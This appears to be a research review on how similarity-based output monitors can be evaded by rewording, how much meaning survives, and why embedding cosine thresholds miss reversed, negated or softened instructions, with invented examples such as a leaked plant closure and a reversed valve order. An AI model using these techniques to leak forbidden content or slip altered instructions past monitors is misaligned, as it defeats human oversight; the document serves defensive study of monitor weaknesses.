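# Rewriting text to evade similarity-based output monitors, and how much meaning survives

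## What similarity monitors check and what counts as evading one

A similarity-based output monitor compares a language model's text with a reference text and computes a score for how alike the two are. If the score crosses a preset threshold, the monitor acts, for instance by blocking the reply or alerting a person. Engineers like these monitors because they run fast and a single number is easy to log. They use them to keep a chatbot on its subject or to confirm that a rewritten instruction has kept its meaning.

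A model could reword its output to get past such a check. It is less clear how much of its message would survive, and hardly anyone has measured that directly with a capable model as the writer. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related work, much of it on people who disguise their writing style. Using that evidence requires some definitions.

### From text to score

Before a computer can compare two texts, it has to turn each into a list of numbers. The simplest way is to count words. For example, the commands "open the valve", "close the valve" and "shut that tap" contain seven different words between them. Counting how often each of those words appears in a command turns that command into a row of ones and zeros.

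The usual way to compare two such rows, A and B, is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the rows' matching entries. Each term in the denominator is the length of a row, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value is 1 when the rows point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Word counts are never negative, so they always give a value between 0 and 1. Because the formula divides by length, pasting a text in twice doesn't change its score.

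"Open the valve" and "close the valve" share two of their three words. Their word-count vectors have a dot product of 2 and a length of √3 each, so their cosine is 2/3, or about 0.67. "Close the valve" and "shut that tap" share no words, so their cosine is 0. Comparing word counts therefore gives two opposite commands a higher similarity score than two versions of the same command.

Embeddings are meant to fix this. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a trained model assigns to a text so that related texts lie near each other. "Shut" and "close" are then treated as related. The cosine formula stays the same, and only the numbers that go into it change. Embeddings fix the problem only partly, and researchers have begun to measure how well they work.

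Some monitors measure overlap in wording instead of cosine similarity. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a public classifier meant to catch email assistant replies that copy a planted instruction from stored emails. DonkeyRail compares the reply with ten retrieved records using three older measures. BLEU counts shared runs of words, ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, and METEOR matches single words, allowing for shared stems and synonyms. For each measure, the classifier keeps the highest value among the ten records, so the three values may come from different emails. A formula then combines them into one score between 0 and 1.

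The last step compares the score, however it was computed, with a fixed threshold, set once and applied to every text. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, describes the common form of the procedure, which is to embed two texts, compute their cosine similarity and compare it with a constant. In the shipped code that Frias read, the constants ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. One sensible way to pick a cutoff is to score a batch of acceptable texts and base the cutoff on their scores. Xiao did this with 192 legitimate replies and set the cutoff just above the fourth-highest score. This allows at most three false alarms in that batch, or under 2%, but the rate could be higher in other batches.

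### Too close or too far

Similarity monitors do one of two jobs. A match monitor flags output that is too close to something on a list or in a store. DonkeyRail, for example, raises an alert at a score of 0.5 or more. A drift monitor flags output that is too far from what it should say. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes one in an assistant for railway engineers. The software embeds the assistant's answer and its source passages, averages the cosine similarities between the answer and each passage, and rejects the answer if the average is below 0.5. Using the maximum score suits a match monitor because one close record is enough to suspect copying, while an average suits a drift monitor because an answer on the subject should be fairly close to all of its sources.

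A single system can contain both match and drift checks. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe the checks that the ride-hailing company Uber built for its customer-facing AI agents. One design they tried embedded each incoming and outgoing message and compared it with stored examples of permitted and prohibited messages. Resemblance to a prohibited example works as a match check, and resemblance to a permitted one works as a drift check. This was the fastest of the four designs they considered, but they rated its accuracy low and found that the example lists took a lot of work to maintain, so Uber deployed a language model as the judge instead. Similarity monitors are in use, but a company that can spend more and accept slower responses may well choose another method.

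Evading a match monitor means lowering the similarity score while keeping the meaning, whereas evading a drift monitor means changing the meaning while keeping the score high. The texts and scores in the example below are invented, and both monitors use a cutoff of 0.80.

| Monitor | Reference text | Model's text | Score | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | "The Leeds plant will close for good in March." (forbidden) | "Come March, our Leeds factory shuts permanently." | 0.72 | flag at 0.80 or above | passes |
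| Drift | "Keep the valve closed while the tank is filling." (required) | "Keep the valve open while the tank is filling." | 0.95 | flag below 0.80 | passes |

The first rewrite reveals the whole secret, and the second reverses a safety instruction by changing one word, yet neither score triggers the monitor. A match cutoff of 0.70 would catch the Leeds sentence, but it would also flag harmless sentences about factories in Leeds. Catching the valve instruction would require a drift cutoff above 0.95, which would also reject many accurate paraphrases. The 0.95 score is invented but plausible, since Frias found a reversed clinical instruction that scored 0.9608 against the original.

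In both cases, the question is how much of the model's intended content reaches the reader. That content is what's on the list for a match monitor, and the departure from the reference for a drift monitor. A rewrite that stays completely faithful to the reference therefore hasn't evaded a drift monitor.

### Measuring what survives

Retained meaning is how much of the original content a reader can still recover from a rewrite, and it is awkward to measure. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023), a survey of more than two decades of work on disguising writing style, reviews the automatic measures researchers use, including BLEU, METEOR and newer tools that compute the cosine similarity between embeddings.

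Those are the same measures that the monitors use. A researcher who tests evasion of a match monitor and then grades the surviving meaning with a similar score has more or less assumed the answer, because every drop in the monitor's score will also count as lost meaning. The Leeds rewrite would score 0.72 even though it tells a reader everything the original did. For drift monitors, the similarity score instead overstates how much meaning survives, and the reversed valve instruction would score 0.95 for faithfulness. Human readers' judgments are therefore better evidence of surviving meaning than another similarity score.

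Another option is to look at what a text causes. Xiao passed an assistant's reply along a chain of other email agents and counted it as functional only if each of the next two agents acted on the instruction inside it. Each agent had to do a sum on a number that had not appeared before, so it could not succeed by copying an earlier result. This measure ignores wording, but it works only for instructions with a checkable effect, which a leaked secret or a slanted summary does not have.

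The case of most interest is text written by a language model more capable than the monitor checking it. A trusted monitor is a model that its operators are confident is not working against them. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) describes a setup in which a trusted monitor watches the actions of a stronger, untrusted model and sends the most suspicious ones for audit. The monitor is usually the weaker model because operators can more easily trust a model too limited to carry out a hidden plan, and because a smaller model is cheap enough to check every action.

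### Hits, false alarms and rankings

Research on detectors repeatedly uses three numbers, which five invented texts can illustrate. Suppose a match monitor scores three bad texts, which repeat forbidden content, at 0.91, 0.84 and 0.72, and two acceptable texts at 0.78 and 0.60.

The true positive rate is the share of bad texts that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it flags. With the cutoff at 0.80, the monitor flags two of the three bad texts and neither of the acceptable ones, so the rates are 67% and 0%. Lowering the cutoff to 0.70 raises them to 100% and 50%. No cutoff classifies all five texts correctly, because one acceptable text scores higher than one of the bad ones.

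AUROC summarizes a detector's ranking without using a cutoff. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad text above a random acceptable one, with a tie counting as half. For example, three bad texts and two acceptable ones form six pairs. If the bad text scores higher in five pairs and lower in the sixth, the AUROC is 5/6 (about 0.83). Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector ranks pairs backwards more often than correctly, and at 0 it scores every acceptable text above every bad one. A drift monitor treats low similarity as suspicious, so researchers first reverse its score, typically by taking 1 minus the cosine similarity.

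A score can have a high AUROC even when the monitor's cutoff is useless. Subtracting 0.15 from all five scores leaves their ranking unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.83. But the highest score is now 0.76, so a monitor with a cutoff of 0.80 catches nothing. Two studies can therefore both be correct when one reports a high AUROC for a score and the other finds that the same score misses nearly everything at its shipped cutoff. For a monitor with a fixed cutoff, the rates at that cutoff matter more than the AUROC.

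Even those rates can be wrong. The public code for DonkeyRail estimated them by interpolating between neighbouring points on a curve, when it should have counted the texts on each side of the threshold. Xiao recounted the results for all 21 published versions of the classifier, and at least one of the two rates changed in every version. In Xiao's worst example, a reported false positive rate of 50% fell to about 1.5% (23 of 1,500 texts).

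A false positive rate also depends on which acceptable texts the tester chooses. Users sometimes ask an assistant to quote an email word for word, and a match monitor will then classify the requested quotation as copying. Half of Xiao's legitimate test set consists of requests to quote or reuse a text. That is a fair way to expose the problem, but the resulting rate is specific to Xiao's mix of requests, and ordinary email may contain far fewer requests of this kind.

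### Disguised authors as a stand-in

Stylometry measures writing style, often to identify an author. It relies on habits writers barely notice, such as how often they use function words like "is" and "that", which carry little meaning of their own.

Authorship attribution means identifying which of a closed set of candidates wrote a text. Authorship verification means deciding whether one particular candidate wrote it, which suits cases where the true author may be missing from any list. Both can work surprisingly well. According to Wang's survey, a model with several hundred hand-built features can identify the right author out of 50 more than 90% of the time, given several thousand words of writing, and researchers have identified the right author out of 100,000 in over a fifth of cases.

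Some people, most obviously whistleblowers, have reasons to resist authorship analysis. Authorship obfuscation means rewriting a text so that nobody can identify its author, while keeping its content. Impersonation means rewriting it so that the analysis points to another chosen author. Wang calls this imitation, or "framing" when it steers a classifier towards one particular person.

Wang demonstrates obfuscation on a small scale, using a simple classifier based on function words and about 6,500 words from each of 17 authors. The classifier ranked the true author of a held-back sample first, with a probability of about 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a random guess. After Wang machine-translated the sample into German and back, the classifier ranked the true author third. Wang calls the two versions equivalent in meaning, and they mostly are, but a "one of a kind product" became "an asing product",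 and a company that had held its market "over" its competitors now held it "via" them. A patient reader can get past both errors, but they still lose some meaning, and the classifier's ranking doesn't measure that loss.

Authorship verification closely resembles similarity monitoring. In both, software scores a text against reference writing and makes a decision, and the writer can change only the text. A verifier that reports "same author" when two samples score above a threshold works like a match monitor, with a person's earlier writing as the reference. Obfuscation makes a text less similar to that reference, as evading a match monitor requires. Impersonation makes a text more similar to a reference while keeping the writer's own message, much as a model would have to do to evade a drift monitor.

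The field also rightly requires a good disguise to fool the classifier, keep the meaning and remain grammatical, and many of the studies try to measure all three. Wang points out that scrambling a document with random words may well prevent identification, but it also prevents communication. Few other fields have studied for so long how far a writer can move a score without losing the message.

Findings from stylometry apply only partly to similarity monitors. Stylometry usually needs several thousand words of reference writing per candidate author and several hundred words of the text in question, while a monitor may have to judge a single sentence. Wang's survey leaves out text written by large language models, so much of the older evidence concerns people and simpler software.

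The main difference between authorship obfuscation and monitor evasion is that obfuscation hides who wrote a text, whereas a misbehaving model would need to hide what the text does. A whistleblower's memo succeeds if everyone understands it and no one can tell who sent it. This is possible because many of the features stylometric classifiers use have little to do with the subject, so a writer can change function words and sentence length with little loss of meaning. A model facing a match monitor has to convey the same content that is on the monitor's list. If the monitor's score depends mostly on wording, the model is in nearly the same position as the whistleblower. If the score depends on content, it is harder to lower it while keeping the meaning, and success at disguising authors would make evasion look easier than it is.

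## Audits of whether similarity scores track meaning

Frias ran the most direct test of whether similarity scores respond to wording or content. The audit covered one drift monitor in production, several open-source components that work the same way, and the embedding models behind them. The drift monitor failed completely, but some of the embedding models did much better, so embeddings alone don't explain the failure.

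### A drift monitor that approved everything

The monitor compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alert if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias ran 56 rewrites through it, each with an edit that broke the meaning, such as a deleted constraint, an added negation, a changed quantity or a "must" softened to "should". The monitor raised no alerts for these rewrites or for the 15 faithful ones in the comparison group.

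Rewrites that did not preserve the original meaning scored between 0.832 and 0.9997 against their originals, and faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, all well above 0.60. One edit changed the clinical instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an order to administer the drug, and the result still scored 0.9608.

A stricter cutoff would barely have helped, because the scores of the two groups overlap almost entirely. Frias measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of broken texts that a monitor flags and the share of faithful texts that it passes. A monitor that approves everything gets 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Frias searched for the best possible cutoff using the test texts themselves, which favors the monitor, and still reached only 0.573 on the development set and 0.550 on a held-out set. A language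 model had written the held-out set in a separate session, without access to the development set or the project's code.

Some kinds of edit were harder to detect than others:

| Kind of edit | AUROC, development set | AUROC, held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Added negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

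Similarity scores did about as well as guessing on negation, which has the worst reputation, and far worse than guessing on weakened obligations and changed quantities. In the development set, every faithful rewrite looked more suspicious than every weakened instruction, even though weakening an instruction changes its meaning. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) gives a human ranking of four expressions of obligation in which "must" comes first and "should" comes third. A monitor that relies on these scores protects a safety rule least against an edit that makes the rule optional.

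Nobody designed these 56 edits to evade the monitor, so the audit can't show how much a capable model could achieve by trying. But small changes like these can get past the monitor without deliberate effort.

### Why a reversal scores higher than a restatement

Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, whereas restating it faithfully in new words changes most of the sentence. The Jaccard index measures this overlap by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. "Keep the valve closed while the tank is filling" shares seven of nine words with the same sentence using "open" instead of "closed", an overlap of 0.78. It shares one of 14 with "Leave that tap shut until filling finishes", an overlap of 0.07. In Frias's texts, natural reversals averaged about 0.72 and full restatements about 0.06. Any score that depends heavily on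 shared wording will be higher for the reversal than for the restatement.

Similarity scores track meaning even less well in long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 40-odd-word sentence announcing that funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave a higher score of 0.98.

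The same pattern can mislead people who test embeddings. If they write reversals and restatements in the natural way, the reversals stay closer to the original wording than the restatements do throughout the test set, and every encoder appears to perform worse than chance. Frias simulated this on two tasks with seven embedding models, two of which ran under two different settings, so nine configurations produced 18 results. The AUROC for telling same from opposite meaning was exactly 0 in 13 of them and never above 0.040.

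Frias also failed to control for shared wording at first. An early headline claim was that reversals moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 comparisons. With shared wording held equal, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Some of the more pessimistic claims about embeddings and negation may come from test sets with this flaw.

### Separating wording from meaning

To avoid the flaw, Frias built a test set that crosses meaning (same or opposite) with wording (close or distant). These invented examples show the four combinations for the valve instruction:

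| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | "Keep the valve shut while the tank is filling." | "Leave that tap shut until filling finishes." |
| **Opposite meaning** | "Keep the valve open while the tank is filling." | "Open that tap as soon as filling starts." |

One task was to judge whether two hypotheses were the same, and the other was to judge whether a constraint had survived a rewrite. Each task had ten starting texts, and each text had one variant of each of four kinds. This gave ten pairs for each combination of task and kind, or 80 in total. The procedure matched word overlap without using any of the encoders under test.

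All nine configurations separated close from distant wording almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.975 or higher. Their AUROCs for meaning ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The production monitor's configuration scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, no better than guessing.

The most important comparison for a drift monitor is between a reversal and a paraphrase that each share about 72% of their words with the original. The two best encoders did considerably better on this comparison, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90 across the two tasks. So some embeddings carry information about whether an instruction has been reversed, and an operator's choice of encoder matters a good deal.

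A fixed threshold discards most of that information. The best cutoffs for closely worded and distantly worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264, and a monitor can't distinguish the two kinds of pair from the cosine alone. Frias took five cutoffs from shipped code and vendor advice (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) and applied each to every configuration and task. Over the 90 combinations, balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700, and the median was 0.525.

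Two popular open-source components made the same kind of error at their default settings. LlamaIndex's answer grader, which accepts an answer at a cosine of 0.8, accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. LangChain's redundancy filter, which deletes documents as duplicates at 0.95, deleted the disagreeing document between 20% and 90% of the time. Frias also read four component test suites and found no case in which two texts shared their wording but reached opposite decisions, so developers who relied on those tests could not have noticed the problem.

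These figures come from one author, one deployed system and small corpora of short instructions, which one language model generated and one person labelled. With ten pairs per cell, the estimates are imprecise. The best AUROC, 0.900, has a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 matched comparisons clearly beat chance. The ranking of encoders could easily change on other texts. The 0-of-56 result is more reliable, at least for that monitor and that kind of edit, because even the lowest-scoring text was 0.23 above the alarm threshold.

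### Newer embedding models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that larger or more recent encoders have partly solved the problem, depending on what the edit changes.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested two large embedding models on sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that reused the original's words with a different meaning. A model succeeded if it placed the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Both models were nearly perfect when the distractor replaced a named entity, but did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did something to whom. A monitor built on such a model would probably catch a reply about the wrong company but could well miss a false statement about the right one.

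Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, altered English texts in one of four ways and tested whether embedding models still matched a translation to the unaltered version. Negation was the easiest alteration to detect in all three of their datasets. Swapped roles, antonyms and more general terms (such as "bird" for "penguin") were harder. This is consistent with the order to administer a drug, which an antonym reversed. Accuracy also fell by about 15% between single sentences and paragraphs, even though only one sentence in each paragraph had changed. The models were fairly small and worked across languages, which is harder than comparing two English texts, as a monitor might. But the effect of length is still a concern for monitors that score whole replies.

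Recent embedding models can still miss negation. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) used a language model to negate key facts in documents, added the altered versions to the search collection, and measured how well the top 20 results covered the facts a user wanted. On five of the six collections, two recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a Jina v5 model, lost more on the main ranking measure than BM25, an old method that matches words. On the sixth, no method's score moved by more than 0.02. The widest gap was on a collection where the embedding models lost 0.27 and 0.25 points and BM25 lost 0.13. Models that link text with audio have a similar weakness. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), they placed a negated phrase at least as close to its positive counterpart as to a faithful paraphrase.

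Embedding models do worse on numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% or 5%. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The best models reached about 70% on percentages, but accuracy on four-digit whole numbers was at chance. This task is harder than a drift monitor's, because the model has to register that 20 is more than 15, while a monitor only has to detect that a figure has changed.

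Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, got similar results from a simpler test of whether nearby quantities get similar embeddings. In both of the models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because "2.5 meters" and "7.5 meters" look alike as strings. Across 24 models, the embeddings ranked pairs of quantities correctly 68% of the time on average, and newer and larger models had no clear advantage. The encoder behind the production drift monitor, nomic-embed-text-v1.5, scored 64%. Opitz and Michail also tried learning new weights for the dimensions of each embedding, in case the embeddings contained information that cosine similarity missed, but this raised average accuracy by less than two percentage points.

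Most of this evidence counts against drift monitors. For a match monitor, what matters is how far a faithful rewrite lowers the score, and the evidence on that is more favourable to embeddings. The 15 faithful rewrites in Frias's audit all scored at least 0.869, so a match monitor with the same encoder and a cutoff of 0.80 would have flagged every one. It would also have flagged all 56 texts with a broken meaning, including the order to do the opposite. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports cosines above 0.99 between reference summaries and answers from four language models, though the answers shared under 8% of their single words with the references on the BLEU measure. The encoder may give scores that high to almost any two texts on the same subject, and the researchers note that such similarity doesn't mean that one text follows from the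 other.

*PTEB* (2025) reports that average performance fell on 18 of 20 datasets when a language model paraphrased the texts in standard embedding tests. Replacing words is thus a less reliable way to evade a score based on embeddings than one based on word counts, but it still changes the embedding score.

### Attempts at repair

Frias tried the fixes an engineer would probably try. Replacing the encoder with the one that did best in the balanced test gave balanced accuracy of 0.485 on the development set and 0.433 on the held-out set, both below chance.

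A more careful fix used a formula that combined the cosine with the Jaccard index, which measures word overlap. Frias had predicted in writing that it would work, but it scored 0.750 on the development set and only 0.533 on the held-out set. A team that could test only on its own texts would have deployed it. The formula depended on a stable relation between wording and faithfulness, which didn't exist. Overlaps for faithful rewrites ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 in the development set and from 0.06 to 0.79 in the held-out set. A model that chose its wording to suit a monitor would deliberately shift that relation again.

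The audit also includes a natural language inference model, which reads two texts together and judges whether one follows from the other. Its AUROC was 0.831 on the development set and 0.533 on the held-out set. On this evidence, an off-the-shelf model isn't enough, even though reading both texts together seems like the right approach.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble from a single cosine. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, adapt a geometric result about models that link images and text. Suppose an encoder has to keep a text close to each of the things it mentions. The best embedding for a text that combines two elements x₁ and x₂ is then roughly their sum, rescaled to length 1:

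e(x₁x₂) ≈ (e(x₁) + e(x₂)) / ‖e(x₁) + e(x₂)‖

A sum is the same in any order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get nearly the same embedding. Ralev and colleagues conclude that any encoder that groups texts by content in this way must fail to separate some pairs from true paraphrases by any fixed margin, even though the texts in each pair differ in roles, negation or which word a modifier belongs to. They do not show that such pairs are common. Real encoders only approximate the sum, so the result is compatible with the AUROCs of up to 0.90 in Frias's balanced test.

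Training can push these pairs apart. Ralev and colleagues trained four encoders with and without examples of near-identical sentences that differ in meaning. The examples lowered the similarity scores for negated sentences and reversed spatial relations, but had less effect on swapped roles. They also reduced search quality on unrelated material, by 8% to 9% for three of the encoders and by 40% for the fourth.

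Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, achieved a better trade-off between handling negation and general performance by training on a wider range of negations together with hedged statements. Before training, their encoder rated "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). After training, the scores were 0.39 and 0.85. The average on four negation tests rose from 32 to 54, while the average on 56 general datasets fell from 58.8 to 57.1. The search component of that general average fell further, from 43.1 to 35.8, which is consistent with what Ralev and colleagues found.

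This training might not help the encoder detect weakened obligations, and it could even make detection worse. Truong and colleagues trained the encoder to treat "I will probably go to school" as a good match for "I will go to school", because a hedged statement is closer to the original than a negated one. That is sensible for search, but a drift monitor needs to catch similar softening, such as "must" becoming "should". An encoder trained to match hedged statements with their originals might also score this change as a close match, though nobody seems to have tested this.

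A more promising design uses cosine similarity for a quick first pass, then adds a second check. Ralev and colleagues compared every word piece in one text with every word piece in the other and trained a small network on the resulting grid of similarities. The network reliably separated altered sentences from true matches in their synthetic test, but they didn't test it on texts by a writer trying to evade it.

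### Calibrating a score against people

A similarity cutoff is hard to interpret until people have judged the texts on either side of it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues collected such judgments in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). They studied two programs that replaced words in a review with synonyms until a classifier changed its label. Both programs had built-in similarity checks meant to preserve meaning. Ten judges rated each example on whether the changes had preserved its meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The two programs' average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70, well below 4 ("agree").

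Morris and colleagues then generated new examples at minimum cosines from 0.95 to 0.99 and repeated the survey. On average, judges agreed that the meaning had survived when the minimum was about 0.98. When the researchers applied that minimum, along with a stricter limit on individual word swaps and a grammar checker, one attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Much of its earlier success had come from changing what the reviews said. Other claims about evasion may be inflated in the same way, although current language models rewrite text far better than a program that swaps single words.

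The 0.98 figure is specific to one encoder and one kind of edit. If used as a general cutoff for drift, it would pass some of Frias's broken instructions, which scored as high as 0.9997, and reject most rewrites that used new words.

The judges' answers also depended on the question. Morris and colleagues warn that when a survey asks how "similar" two sentences are, people tend to give high ratings to sentences that share many words, even if the meanings differ. People can make the same mistake as the encoders unless the survey asks about meaning directly.

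Another approach is to score texts whose relation is already known. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) did this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, using novels with more than one English translation. They used P-SP, a score that averages embeddings learned from a large collection of paraphrases. Two translations of the same paragraph averaged 0.76, and random pairs of paragraphs from the same book averaged 0.09. They then counted a rewrite as keeping its meaning if it scored above 0.76.

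The wide gap is good evidence that P-SP distinguishes paraphrases from other passages with the same characters and setting. But neither group contains a paragraph with one crucial fact reversed, so the calibration doesn't show how such a paragraph would score. Given how other embedding scores behave, it could score well above 0.76.

Some checks against human ratings are less thorough. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used cosine similarity to measure how much meaning survived when language models rewrote people's texts. As a check, four of the researchers rated 20 pairs of original and rewritten texts, and the average was 2.97 out of 3. This suggests that those rewrites were faithful, but it can't show that cosine similarity would have dropped for unfaithful ones, because the sample had almost none.

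### The circularity problem

If researchers measure retained meaning with the same kind of similarity score the monitor uses, that choice partly determines their result. The size of the effect depends on the monitor's cutoff for flagging text and the researchers' cutoff for counting meaning as retained.

Let S be the similarity between a rewrite and the reference text. A match monitor flags the rewrite when S is at least t. Suppose the researchers count the meaning as intact when S is at least k. A successful evasion has to satisfy both conditions:

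k ≤ S < t

If the meaning threshold k is equal to or higher than the monitor's cutoff t, no score can meet the threshold and stay below the cutoff, so evasion with the meaning intact is impossible by definition. With a cutoff of 0.70 and a meaning threshold of 0.76, for instance, the experiment would report no successful evasions however well the model wrote. If k is lower than t, some rewrites can qualify, but the researchers have set the range of qualifying scores themselves.

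For a drift monitor, the error is in the opposite direction. The monitor passes a text when S is at least t. If the researchers count any text with S of at least k as faithful, and k is no higher than t, then every text that passes counts as faithful and the researchers will never record a miss. They would count the order to administer the study drug, which scored 0.9608, as an accurate rewrite.

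Using different scores to measure evasion and meaning reduces the problem only if the scores respond to different things. Krishna and colleagues used P-SP both to check that their paraphrases kept the meaning and to search for those paraphrases in a store of earlier outputs. A rewrite that scored low enough on P-SP to escape that search would also have been less likely to count as a paraphrase. They limited this problem by also having people rate the paraphrases and running a second search based on word matching. Their tests on detectors of machine-written text don't have this overlap.

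Rewrites with similar cosine scores can differ widely on a second measure of meaning. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that tones down emotional writing in two modes. Their average cosines with the original texts were almost equal, at 0.846 and 0.827. An inference model classified the original and the rewrite as agreeing in 95.1% of cases for one mode but only 27.8% for the other. Outright contradictions were rare in both. The latter mode had added supplementary text, which barely affected the cosine, although a drift monitor should catch unrequested additions. Measures of retained meaning can also rank methods in opposite orders, as happened in one experiment on disguising writing style.

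*perturber* (2026), a tool that rewrites questions without changing their meaning, provides some evidence that cosine similarity does track meaning. It used a language model to judge whether each rewrite still asked the same thing, and cosine similarity closely tracked the judge's verdicts across the types of rewrite. Because cosine similarity therefore added nothing, the tool left it out and paired the judge with edit distance, which counts changes to the characters and was almost unrelated to the verdicts. Cosine similarity may be a fair guide to meaning when nobody is trying to exploit it and the test contains few rewrites that reverse the meaning by changing one word, but an experiment on evasion meets neither condition.

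Human judgment and question answering can both measure preserved meaning independently of similarity scores. In question answering, readers see only the rewrite and answer questions about the original, and their accuracy shows how much of the content survived. This test suits leaked secrets particularly well, because what matters is whether the reader learns the secret.

Software offers a stricter test because a program either still works or doesn't. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a widely used Python library, released a version rewritten by an AI coding agent and gave it a more permissive licence. The original author objected. The maintainer replied that JPlag, a tool for detecting copied code, had measured at most 1.29% similarity to the previous version. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository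 Rewriting*, tested whether such a score shows that code is independent of the original. They had three coding agents rebuild each of six open-source projects from scratch three times, with the original code available throughout. JPlag ignores names and layout and looks for shared runs of code structure, so it resembles a match monitor that measures wording.

Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% similarity, and 34 of those also passed every test of whether they behaved like the original. Moumoula and colleagues never asked the agents to hide any copying, so the low scores were a by-product of the request for a new design. The scores also varied widely between identical runs. In 7 of the 18 combinations of project and agent, the three attempts fell on both sides of 25%, so chance alone would often have decided whether a monitor with that cutoff raised an alarm.

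The tests had only five or six cases per project and covered between 20% and 58% of the original code. The agents could also run the tests and fix their work until it passed. A model rewriting a paragraph has no similar test of whether a reader will still understand it.

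## What detection theory proves and what it leaves open

A proof can cover every way to reword a message, including those that only a future model would find, while an experiment can test only some of them. Most of the relevant theorems concern telling machine text from human text. They set firm limits on that task, but we can conclude much less from them about a monitor that looks for forbidden or altered content.

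### The question in symbols

Let S(x) be the similarity between a text x and the reference, and let t be the threshold. Choose a message, and let C be the set of all texts that carry it. A model can evade a match monitor with the message intact exactly when

min S(x) over x in C < t

For a drift monitor, the message is a departure from the reference, and evasion is possible exactly when

max S(x) over x in C ≥ t

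A single text can prove that evasion is possible. For example, "Come March, our Leeds factory shuts permanently" evades the invented match monitor because it scores 0.72, below the cutoff of 0.80. Proving that evasion is impossible would mean checking every text in C, and nobody can list them all. An audit that finds no evasion therefore doesn't show that a monitor is safe.

Messages can also survive in part. Let m(x) be the share of the message that a reader recovers from x. For a match monitor, the most useful quantity is

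R(t) = max m(x) over all x with S(x) < t

R(t) is the most meaning that any text can keep while staying under the cutoff t. Lowering t shrinks the set of permitted texts, so R(t) can only fall or stay the same. A good match monitor would have a low R(t) at a cutoff that still lets ordinary text through. A real model may not find the best permitted text, so R(t) is an upper limit on how much meaning its text can keep.

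### What a score discards

If two texts have the same score, any rule that uses only the score must treat them alike. This is why moving the cutoff could not fix the production drift monitor that Frias audited.

A more general version of this result compares two sources of text, such as an honest model and a misbehaving one. Each source gives every possible text some probability. The total variation distance (TV) between sources P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of texts E:

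TV(P, Q) = max |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over all texts. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text can come from both. In this invented example, the reference is "Keep the valve closed while the tank is filling."

| Text | Score | Honest model | Misbehaving model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep the valve shut while the tank is filling." | 0.95 | 45% | 5% |
| "Keep the valve open while the tank is filling." | 0.95 | 5% | 45% |
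| "Leave that tap shut until filling finishes." | 0.80 | 45% | 5% |
| "Open that tap as soon as filling starts." | 0.80 | 5% | 45% |

The probabilities differ by 0.40 in each row, for a total of 1.60, so TV is half that, or 0.80. Someone who reads the texts and flags both "open" instructions catches 90% of the misbehaving model's output, with a false positive rate of 10%. But each model's output scores 0.95 half the time and 0.80 half the time, so the TV between their scores is 0, and a monitor that uses only the score can do no better than guess.

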